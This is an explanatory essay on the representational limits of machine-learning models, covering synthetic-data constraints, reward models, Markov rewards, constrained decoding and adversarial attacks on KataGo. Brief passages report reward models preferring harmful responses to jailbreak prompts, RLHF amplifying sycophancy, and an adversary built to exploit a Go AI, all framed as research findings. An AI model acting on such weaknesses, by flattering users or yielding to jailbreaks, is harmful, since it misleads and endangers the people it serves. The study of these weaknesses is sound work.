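Some models generate whole rows instead of predicting one column, for example to produce realistic patient records that can be shared without revealing anyone's data. The columns of a table often obey hard constraints. A patient's lowest haemoglobin reading, for instance, can't exceed the highest.

Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, counted how often five neural generators broke such rules on six datasets. Each dataset had 4 to 31 rules, all linear inequalities. The share of generated rows that broke at least one rule ranged from 3 to 100 per cent and was above 50 per cent in 16 of the 30 cases. On WiDS, the dataset with the haemoglobin readings, four of the five generators broke a rule in more than 95 per cent of rows.

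A generator can always obey the haemoglobin rule if it produces the lowest reading and a gap of $\max(0,z)$, where $z$ is any number, then adds the two to get the highest reading. Neural networks can therefore represent the rule, although a particular generator may lack such a step.

Violation rates can be high even when errors are small. If a patient had only one test, the lowest and highest readings are equal, and a tiny random error in each puts them in the wrong order half the time. With ten such pairs of columns and independent errors, 99.9 per cent of rows would break at least one rule. This may partly explain the high rates on WiDS.

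Stoian and colleagues added a constraint layer that corrects each row, much like the projection layers for physical limits. It goes through the columns in a fixed order, works out the range that the rules and earlier columns allow for each one, and moves any value outside this range to the nearest end. If a row has a lowest reading of 13 and a highest of 11, the layer raises the highest to 13 when it handles the lowest first, and otherwise lowers the lowest to 11. Before training, it also derives the rules that the given ones imply. For instance, $x_1\ge x_2$ and $x_2>5$ imply $x_1>5$, so the layer enforces $x_1>5$ before it reaches $x_2$.

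The layer eliminated all violations and hardly slowed the generators down. The researchers measured the quality of the generated rows by training classifiers on them and testing the classifiers on real data. Training the generators with the layer usually improved the classifiers, raising their average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) by up to 0.065. Adding the layer only after training made little difference to quality, but still guaranteed that every row obeyed the rules.

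Linear inequalities can't express rules with alternatives, such as "if the house is in this postal area, it costs more than $400,000". Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, extended the method to these. The table gives the lowest and highest share of rows that broke a rule among five generators:

| Dataset | No layer | Layer for linear rules only | New layer |
|---|---|---|---|
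| URL | 7–23% | 4–9% | 0% |
| CCS | 17–79% | 8–56% | 0% |
| LCLD | 7–70% | 3–82% | 0% |
| Heloc | 45–81% | 0–27% | 0% |
| House | 100% | 3–100% | 0% |

On House, the older layer cut the share of invalid rows from 100 per cent to between 3 and 24 per cent for four of the five generators, so most of their invalid rows had broken only simple linear rules.

Rules with alternatives, however, can create a real representational barrier. Suppose a value must be either at most 200 or at least 400. A continuous generator turns random noise into rows, so if one noise value gives 150 and another gives 450, some noise value between them must give 300. A steeper function makes such rows rarer but never removes them, as with the unit step. The generator can avoid them only by always producing the same alternative or by including a discontinuous operation. The new layer is such an operation, because it moves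 299 to 200 and 301 to 400. Since a continuous generator could make the forbidden values very rare, this barrier can't explain rates above 50 per cent.

A simpler remedy is to discard invalid rows and generate new ones. On House, this produced no valid rows in 24 hours. On the other four datasets, discarding rows lowered the F1 score of classifiers trained on the remaining rows in 17 of 20 cases, while the new layer raised it in 19 of 20.

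More recent generators still make such mistakes. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) shows rows from TabDiff, a diffusion model, that look plausible in each column but combine values that don't belong together. *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) examines a census table in which each level of education corresponds to exactly one number of years, and argues that what matters is whether any row violates this rule. Rare violations can do more harm than frequent ones, because spot checks miss them and they cause problems later, when another program filters or joins the data on the affected column.

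## Can a reward model represent what people want?

Nobody can write down complete rules for what makes a chatbot's answer good, so developers usually train a reward model on human judgements. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model, typically a language model with a new output layer, learns from many such choices to give each response a score. Developers then use these scores to train the chatbot, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

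A reward model that gives each response a single score puts all the responses in one order. If people's choices fit no single order, such a model can't reproduce them, whatever its size. Even a model that fits the choices perfectly can fail to represent what people want, because the data don't record who was judging or by what standard.

### A cycle that no scores can fit

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores $r$ of two responses into the probability that a judge prefers the first:

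$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A response that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88 per cent chance. Training minimises the average of $-\ln\sigma(r(\text{winner})-r(\text{loser}))$ over the recorded comparisons, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

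Suppose judges prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time. To predict this, each winner would need a lead of $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.847$. But the three leads, $r(A)-r(B)$, $r(B)-r(C)$ and $r(C)-r(A)$, always add up to zero. For a pair with lead $d$, the expected loss is

$$\ell(d) = -0.7\ln\sigma(d)-0.3\ln\sigma(-d)$$

This function is convex, so its average over three leads that sum to zero is at least $\ell(0)=\ln 2=0.693$. The loss is therefore lowest when all the scores are equal, and the model then predicts 50 per cent for every pair. A predictor that knew the true percentages would have a loss of 0.611. The difference of 0.082 is approximation error, which more comparisons cannot reduce.

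With a finite sample, one response will have won slightly more often by luck, so its fitted score will be higher. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to favour that response.

### Scoring pairs instead

A model that reads both responses together can represent a cycle, since it can give each pair its own answer. But ranking 100 responses this way takes 4,950 comparisons instead of 100 scores, and the answer may change when the two responses swap places. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each response a vector instead of a score. With two entries per vector, the log-odds that $a$ beats $b$ are

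$$s(a \succ b) = a_1b_2 - a_2b_1$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign. If every vector has the form $(r,1)$, the formula reduces to $r(a)-r(b)$, so the new class contains every Bradley-Terry model. It can also represent cycles. For example, if A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, at $(1,0)$, $(-0.5,0.87)$ and $(-0.5,-0.87)$, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 0.87, or 70.4 per cent of the time. This nearly matches the cycle above. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with enough entries can represent any table of pairwise preferences.

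RewardBench tests whether a model prefers the better of two responses. With a 2-billion-weight language model as the base, the Bradley-Terry model averaged 74.9 per cent on this test and the best vector model averaged 82.3 per cent. With an 8-billion-weight base, the averages were 90.6 and 91.9 per cent.

Cycles are unlikely to explain the larger gain. A bigger network raised the Bradley-Terry result by 16 points, which should not have happened if cycles were the cause, because no network can represent a cycle by giving each response a single score. RewardBench also consists mostly of separate pairs, which a single ranking can always satisfy. The vector model probably trained or generalised better on the smaller network. The results give no sign that cycles are a major source of error, but a test made of separate pairs is poorly suited to detecting them.

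To test cycles, Zhang and colleagues built four small datasets, with 216 to 363 examples each, from responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They looked for cases where A beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The vector model predicted 100 per cent of the choices, and the Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50 and 63 per cent. A ranking can satisfy at most two of the three choices in such a cycle, so 63 per cent is close to the maximum of 67. The researchers selected these cases by switching criteria, so the results do not show how often cycles occur. A simpler solution would be to give an ordinary scoring model the criterion as an extra input, so that it could rank the responses one way for honesty and another way for helpfulness.

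Chatbots trained with the vector model did not clearly improve. In one comparison, their win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 48.3 per cent, up from 44.2 with Bradley-Terry scores, but their responses were 20 per cent longer. After a correction for length, the win rate was 37.7 per cent, down from 42.2.

### Consistent judges, inconsistent data

Cycles can arise even if every judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose three judges rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, and different remedies remove different parts of the resulting error:

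| What the model scores | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|
| Each response | 0.693 |
| Each pair of responses | 0.637 |
| Each response, given the judge's identity | 0 |

A richer model class removes the approximation error of 0.057. The remaining 0.637 can't be reduced unless the data record who made each choice, and then ordinary scores are enough. The 70 per cent cycle is slightly too strong for consistent judges alone to produce, because each ranking satisfies at most two of the three preferences, which limits average agreement with the three preferences to 67 per cent.

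*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if each judge ranks the responses at random, the chance of a cycle somewhere in the majority's preferences approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. With three judges, any three responses have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, so we would expect six or seven of them to form cycles. The paper proves a similar result for judges who tend to favour some responses over others. These results follow from assumptions about how judges rank responses, not from measurements, and judges who largely agree would produce far fewer cycles.

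Language models' own choices can show the same pattern. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), repeated comparisons by one model can form cycles because they mix samples from several orderings, each of which is consistent on its own.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity, the criterion they applied or their mood that day. The paper proves that standard training combines judgements across hidden contexts according to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by its average rate of winning against the others.

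The proof takes one main step. Suppose we have unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and the model can give each response any score. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{b\ne a}P(a\succ b)=\sum_{b\ne a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$$

The left side is the total of $a$'s actual win rates, and the right side is the total that the scores predict. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so the scores must rank the responses in the order of their total win rates. In the 70 per cent cycle, every response wins half its comparisons on average, which is why the scores are equal.

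*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can reject an option that beats every other one head-to-head. Suppose three judges rank the responses A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so its average win rate is 60 per cent. B loses to A but beats C unanimously, so its average is 70 per cent. The reward model therefore scores B highest. Without C in the comparisons, the model would have scored A highest.

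*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a related case with four responses in two groups. The log-odds, averaged over pairs from different groups, favour the first group, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores favour the second. One pair, in which the first group's response wins 98 per cent of the time, dominates the average log-odds but affects the win rates much less. The example proves only that such a reversal is possible.

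*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) states that any departure from the Bradley-Terry formula, however small, raises the number of comparisons needed for $n$ responses from about $n\ln n$ to about $n^2/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the size of the departure. By this formula, a departure a tenth as large requires a hundred times as many comparisons. That looks like the number needed to estimate every pair's probability separately to within $\gamma$. A developer who can tolerate an error of $\gamma$ has no reason to collect that many.

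### The Pell Grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate hidden context with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college in the United States. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. RLHF so trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, although the information matters a great deal to low-income students.

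Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes and each lose 1 unit of benefit by reading about the grant, while the other 20 per cent each gain 10. Mentioning the grant therefore benefits users by $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$ units on average. Yet 80 per cent of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores that response higher by $\ln 4\approx1.39$. With only two responses, the Bradley-Terry formula fits these percentages exactly, so the approximation error is zero.

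A richer model class would not help, because the comparisons don't record how much each person cares. If low-income students gained only 2 units, mentioning the grant would leave users 0.4 units worse off on average, but the comparisons would look the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. If the model knew each user's income, the chatbot could mention the grant to those who need it. To choose one answer for everyone, the developers would also need to ask users how much the answer matters to them.

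Hidden context can be harmless. If it adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the reward model normally ranks responses by their average benefit.

### Measuring disagreement

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to predict a range of scores for each response. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

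$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives a probability to each of several possible scores. A wide range is a sign that judges disagree about a response for reasons the model can't see.

They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic. For half of the comparisons, judges had chosen the more helpful response, and for the other half the less harmful one. The researchers combined the halves and gave the model no label showing which half a comparison came from. They then gave it pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often it scored the harmful response higher.

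| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The richer output alone made the model slightly worse. The improvement came from judging each response by the bottom 1 per cent of its range, which penalises responses that are very good by one standard and very bad by the other. This cautious rule nearly halved the model's preference for harmful responses but lowered its accuracy on helpfulness by two points. These figures are for the reward models, not for chatbots trained with them.

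The predicted ranges also showed that an input was missing. In the version that predicted a mean and standard deviation, the responses explained 89 and 77 per cent of the variation in scores when the model trained on each half of the data alone, but only 53 per cent when it trained on both. A richer class can thus reveal a missing input and limit the damage, but it can't replace the input. If the developers had recorded the criterion, they could have trained two models and chosen how to combine their scores.

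### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A different limit applies to agents, such as robots, that receive a reward at every step and try to maximise the total. Researchers usually assume that the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward.

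One of their examples is exclusive-or again. Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms and presses a left or right button in each. Its designer wants it to use different buttons in the two rooms but doesn't mind which goes where. With a Markov reward, the robot's total is one amount for its button in the first room plus another for its button in the second. The totals for the two acceptable policies therefore add up to the same amount as the totals for the other two, as with boosted trees that have only one split each. If both acceptable policies earn the maximum, so do left-left and right-right.

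Abel and colleagues also provide a test for whether a suitable reward exists. Each policy's expected total is a linear function of the rewards, so a standard method for solving linear inequalities can look for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same total and every other policy a lower one. The method either finds such rewards or proves that none exist, and its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The test requires a finite environment that the designer knows completely. When Abel and colleagues applied it to random tasks in small environments, some tasks were inexpressible under nearly all the conditions they tried.

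Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, identify three broad kinds of task that Markov rewards mostly can't express:

- balancing several goals in any way other than a weighted sum, such as maximising whichever goal is doing worst
- avoiding risk, such as preferring a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing
- keeping options open, such as always being able to return to the start.

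These results depend on Skalse and Abate's strict definition, which requires the reward to rank every policy correctly, including the bad ones. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy the best, and that policy picks a fixed action in each state, a Markov reward always exists, such as one that gives 1 for the chosen action and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter definition because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones.

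### Adding memory to the state

Adding information to the state removes many of these barriers. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier. The reward isn't Markov if the state records only current requests, but it becomes Markov once the state also records whether an earlier request is still open. Similarly, if the state in the two-room example includes the last button pressed, the designer can give the robot 1 point whenever it presses a different one.

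Memory also helps a reward function represent risk aversion. Suppose the designer values a total of $T$ points at $\sqrt T$, which makes a certain 5 worth 2.24 and the gamble on 11 worth 1.66. If the state includes the running total, the reward for each step can be the increase in its square root. To reward keeping options open, the function needs another input, a map of the environment that shows which states the agent can still return from.

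*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that if preferences over possible histories satisfy the four standard axioms of rational choice, some reward always expresses them, though it may depend on the entire history. A Markov reward is enough exactly when a fifth axiom also holds. This axiom requires that adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. The exclusive-or task violates this axiom, but extra memory removes the violation.

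No amount of memory helps with goals that violate the first four axioms. One axiom, transitivity, rules out cycles of preference. Another, independence, requires that if we prefer one plan to another, we still do so after mixing each equally with the same third plan. A limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose a delivery robot may spill at most 1 per cent of its drinks on average. We prefer a slow plan that spills 0.5 per cent to a fast one that spills 1.5 per cent, because the fast plan exceeds the limit. But if the robot follows a plan without spills half the time, using the fast plan for the other half brings the average to only 0.75 per cent. This is within the limit, so we then prefer the fast plan.

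A richer class of rewards can help instead. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, there is a reward with several components that distinguishes them from other policies.

Reward models for chatbots usually read the whole conversation, so they already have most of the memory that these examples add. The Markov restriction matters more for robots and other agents whose reward depends on a short description of the present. Adding memory also gives the agent more states to learn about, so it needs more experience. Recording 20 yes-or-no facts can multiply the number of states by about a million.

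### Robots that notice when no hypothesis fits

A robot that learns a person's goal usually assumes that the goal is somewhere among its hypotheses. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, let the robot question this assumption. Each hypothesis $\theta$ is a set of weights on features the robot knows about, such as its distance from a table or a laptop, and gives every movement a cost $C_\theta$. The robot assumes that a person chooses the input $u$, a demonstration or a push, with probability proportional to

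$$e^{-\beta C_\theta(u)}$$

A high $\beta$ means the person almost always picks low-cost inputs, and $\beta=0$ means they act at random. Earlier methods fixed $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with $\theta$. If the estimate is low for every $\theta$, none of the robot's hypotheses explains what the person is doing.

For pushes, the robot uses a faster approximation, which compares the actual push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Suppose someone pushes with a force of 10 units. If they are pressing the arm towards the table, perhaps 9 units would have had the same effect on the known features. If they are trying to straighten a tilted cup, and the robot has no feature for tilt, 2 units might have been enough. The estimate of $\beta$ is inversely proportional to the difference between the squared forces, which is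 19 in the first case and 96 in the second, so it is about five times lower for the tilted cup. The robot then changes its weights less, because the push probably concerned something its features don't include.

In a study with 12 participants, a robot arm carried a cup to a table, either too high or at the wrong angle, and the participants corrected it by hand. Each person tried both the new method and one with a fixed $\beta$. When the robot's hypotheses left out the feature the participants were correcting, the new method produced movements significantly closer to the desired ones ($p=0.001$). When the hypotheses included it, the methods did equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method. The robot still couldn't learn the missing feature, but it made fewer wrong changes to the other features.

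The method can miss a bad fit when features are correlated. In a separate test, Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Some demonstrations also happened to avoid a laptop, and from one of these the robot confidently concluded that the goal was to avoid the laptop. The opposite mistake occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. They usually lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once, so a single demonstration looked like a poor fit even though the right hypothesis was available. Combining all 12 demonstrations corrected this.

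A low $\beta$ also doesn't indicate whether the model lacks the right hypothesis or makes a wrong assumption about how people choose their inputs. Misfit is even harder to detect in large reward models, because they can represent so many functions that one of them usually fits any single judgement. Bobu and colleagues expect that detecting it there would require plentiful and varied human input.

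## Can training alone make a model keep a rule without exception?

Some rules allow no exceptions. One missing bracket in a language model's output can crash the program that reads it, and a model with access to a bank account should never make a payment without approval. Training can make violations rare, but it cannot reduce their rate to exactly zero because of the way a language model normally chooses its words.

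### Why every token has some probability

A language model computes a score $z_i$ for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the scores are finite, every $e^{z_i}$ is positive, so every token has a probability above zero. Plain sampling draws each token according to these probabilities, so it can produce any sequence of tokens, including those that break the rule.

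Suppose only two tokens matter, and the allowed one scores $d$ higher than the forbidden one. The forbidden token then has a probability of $1/(1+e^d)$, which is about 1 in 22,000 for $d=10$ and 1 in 485 million for $d=20$. If every training example shows the allowed token, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-d})$. Its slope equals the forbidden token's probability in size, so the gradient that widens the gap shrinks along with that probability. If gradient descent adjusts $d$ directly, halving the probability eventually requires doubling the total number of steps. Real training may be faster, but it also ends with a finite gap.

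A trained model can give some probability to breaking a rule even when its training data contain no exceptions. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, always splits the same text in the same way. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "catt" into "cat" and "t". The sequence "c", "at", "t" therefore never occurs in training, however much text there is. Trained models still give such sequences a very low but nonzero probability, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) also points out.

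As a technical exception, 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability to exactly zero when the logit gap exceeds about 104. But the loss is already negligible at a gap of 20, so training does little to widen the gap further.

Developers can also change how they sample. Always choosing the most likely token excludes all the others, and truncation sampling drops tokens that seem too unlikely. But a cut-off of 1 per cent would still keep a forbidden token if the model gave it 5 per cent in an unusual context, and would remove rare tokens that are acceptable. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) proposes a more careful test, which uses the limits of the output layer to work out which tokens could truly have zero probability. This test is designed to remove implausible tokens, so it can still keep a forbidden token that is plausible.

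Whether softmax creates a representational barrier depends on how much error is tolerable. Some setting of the weights may keep violations to one in a billion outputs, but no setting can rule them out under plain sampling.

### When is one in a million good enough?

A model that breaks a rule once per million outputs will break it about a thousand times in a billion. The table assumes that each output has the same chance of breaking the rule, independently of the others. The last column shows how many outputs a developer must test, without finding a violation, to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than the rate in that row.

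| Violation rate | Expected violations in a billion outputs | Chance of none | Test outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | Practically zero | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 37% | 3 billion |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 | 99% | 300 billion |

A low violation rate is good enough when violations do little harm, or when another program can detect them and retry. If 7 per cent of outputs are malformed and each attempt is independent, three attempts in a row fail 0.03 per cent of the time. When that happens, the program has no output to use, but it never accepts a malformed one.

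A low violation rate isn't good enough when a single violation, such as deleting the only copy of a database, does lasting harm. It also offers little protection against someone who searches for prompts that cause violations, because their prompts are nothing like a random sample.

### Masking the invalid tokens

Many developers need output in JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs, and describe the fields they want in a schema. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), an older GPT-4 model followed complex schemas less than 40 per cent of the time, and a newer one with special training did so 93 per cent of the time. When OpenAI also blocked invalid tokens, the newer model reached 100 per cent.

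Softmax doesn't explain the 7 per cent failure rate, because better training could in principle have removed nearly all of the failures. If an output has 500 tokens, that rate corresponds to about one error in 7,000 tokens. A score gap of 20 at every token would cut failures to roughly one output in a million, and only those remaining violations need something other than training.

OpenAI's method is a form of grammar-constrained decoding, which enforces rules on text as projection layers do on numerical outputs. As *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes it, an incremental parser reads the text so far and lists the tokens that the grammar allows next. The decoder masks every other token by setting its probability to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

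*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a small grammar that accepts 17 strings: 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1. Suppose that at each step a model gives 0 and 1 a probability of 0.45 each and ends the string with probability 0.1.

| Text so far | Allowed next | Probabilities after masking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 or 1 | 0.5 for each |
| 0 | 0 | 1 for 0 |
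| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 for each |
| 10 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 for each |
| 10110 | End | 1 for the end |

After an initial 0, the only valid string left is 00000, so the mask blocks 1 until the string is complete. The finished output fits the grammar regardless of the model's weights or the prompt.

### How masking distorts the choice

The mask guarantees a valid string, but it can change how likely valid strings are relative to each other. The model in the example gives all 17 valid strings the same probability, so each should appear one time in 17. With the mask, 00000 appears half the time and each of the others one time in 32. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works through the same example.

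The distortion arises because the mask checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach one. To keep the model's preferences, the probability of the next token $w$ after the text $x$ should be proportional to

$$P(w\mid x)\,c(xw)$$

where $P$ is the model's own probability, and $c(xw)$ is the chance that the model would finish with a valid string if it continued from $xw$ without a mask. In the example, $c$ is 16 times as high after 1 as after 0, because 16 equally likely strings start with 1 and only one starts with 0. The mask in effect sets $c$ to 1 in both cases.

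Park and colleagues also asked a language model, Mixtral, for a binary string that ends in 1. Without the mask, it did so about 90 per cent of the time. With the mask enforcing this grammar, the figure fell to 30 per cent, because the model often started with 0 and then had to write 00000. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since the total would still be 45 per cent if half the strings started with 1 and 90 per cent of those ended in 1. The rest may come from the fixed length, which can cut a string off before the model has written its final 1.

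Calculating $c$ exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is impractical for long texts. Discarding invalid outputs and trying again would preserve the relative probabilities of valid outputs exactly, but it can take far too long, as it did for one of the generated tables. Park and colleagues developed ASAp, which starts with ordinary masking and improves its estimates of $c$ after each sample. In their illustration, sampling 00000 once lowers the estimate for an initial 0 from 1 to less than one in a billion, so the method almost never starts with 0 again. But according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

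*GrammarRL* (2026) combines masking with training. The model writes under the mask and receives a reward for the complete output, so it can learn to avoid first steps that lead to poor endings. The mask guarantees that the model keeps the rule, and training improves what the model writes within it.

### Rules that a mask can't check

A mask works only if a program can tell from unfinished text whether a valid ending is still possible. Some rules make this hard, and the decoder can reach a point where every next token breaks the rule. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that the decoder then has to backtrack.

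The grammar also has to match what the developer wants. A grammar for an old version of a programming language would block correct code that uses newer features, just as a wrong conservation law excludes the right prediction. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) studies such mismatches. When the constraint matched the target, it helped a small model more than a large one.

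Even output that matches a schema perfectly can contain wrong values. A schema that only requires a drug dose to be a number will accept 500 when the right dose is 50. OpenAI warns about such errors and also lists cases where the output may not match the schema, such as when it reaches its length limit before it is complete or when the model refuses an unsafe request.

Nobody has a grammar that defines harmless text. A mask can block a list of words, but a model can express the same harmful idea with different words. Developers can use a second model, such as a reward model, to judge the content, but that model also learned from examples and makes its own mistakes.

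### Data against architecture in Go

Board games have both kinds of rule. A Go program can mask illegal moves, because legality is easy to check, but no quick check identifies every losing move. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning with a search through possible continuations. It plays far better than any human, but Tony Wang and others trained an adversary to exploit its mistakes. The adversary beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games, although amateurs can beat the adversary.

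Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more training data or a different architecture would remove the weakness. They examined three defences:

- **Extra positions.** KataGo's developer, David Wu, had started a small share of the program's practice games, at most a few tenths of a per cent, from the kinds of position it misjudged.
- **Repeated training.** Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.
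- **A transformer.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, whose layers mainly combine information from neighbouring points, with a transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. More search makes a program stronger, so the table includes the number of search steps per move.

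| Defence | Adversary | Search steps | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | New type of attack | 512 | 91% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Repeated training | Last of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Repeated training | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
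| Repeated training | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Original | 512 | 2.5% |
| Transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence in these rows failed against a new adversary. After training on extra positions to counter a known attack, KataGo never lost to the original adversary, but retraining that adversary raised its win rate from 0 to as much as 92 per cent, using 8 per cent of the computing power that had gone into the defence. The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries differed both in their training and in the search they faced.

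Tseng and colleagues write that Go programs "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs learn easily. Their experiments don't establish that the model class lacks a solution, if that is what they mean. In the repeated training, each new version of KataGo soon beat the previous adversary more than 95 per cent of the time, so the network could represent good play against each attack it had trained against. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong.

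The transformer experiment changed the architecture but left the data mostly unchanged. Like KataGo, the transformer learned from games against itself, in which the troublesome positions are rare. Wu had originally blamed a combination of "convnets + data scarcity", according to *Go has been un-solved*. The transformer's failure is evidence that the weakness doesn't require a convolutional network, but it isn't evidence against data scarcity as a cause. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explains that these positions have an enormous number of variants, and that what the network learns from ordinary positions doesn't carry over to them well enough. An adversary needs to find only one variant that the network still misjudges.

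This suggests estimation error and distribution shift more than a representational barrier, but the experiments can't exclude a barrier. A network that can handle any few variants might still be too small to handle them all, and Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would succeed. They also tested the transformer and repeated adversarial training separately, so we don't know how the two would do together.

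*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), suggests that architecture matters after all. They trained two networks on the same million human games, one purely convolutional and the other alternating convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games that began from positions the original adversary had exploited, the convolutional network lost to that adversary 70 per cent of the time and the mixed network 24 per cent. The mixed network evidently learned more from the same data. But Ju and colleagues used only the old adversary, and KataGo trained with extra positions had also done well against it until Tseng and colleagues retrained the adversary.

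KataGo has since adopted a transformer design. *Transformers are here*, a 2026 announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but no tests against adversaries.

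## How can a researcher tell which kind of failure it is?

The Go experiments did not show whether KataGo lacked data or a suitable architecture, because no single comparison separates all the possible causes. Each test below rules out some of them, so a researcher usually needs several to make a diagnosis.

| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the error close to the noise in repeated labels? | Only better labels or new inputs can help much | Something besides noise adds error |
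| Is training error far below held-out error? | Suspect estimation error or distribution shift | Suspect noise, missing inputs, the model class or training |
| Does some known solution exist in the class? | The class is not the cause | Inconclusive, unless the search covered every possibility |
| Does the model learn a similar, known rule from unlimited data? | Suspect the real data | Suspect the class or training |
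| Does changing one part of the class, with the same data, remove the error? | That part matters, either for what the model can express or for how well it trains | That part alone is not holding the model back |
| Do the remaining errors lie where a theory of the barrier puts them? | The theory gains support | The theory loses support |

### Estimating the noise

Suppose a share $p$ of judges would choose one of two labels for an item. No predictor can match their choices more often than the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. The average of this limit over all items is the highest possible accuracy. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) uses it to estimate the lowest possible error without training a model.

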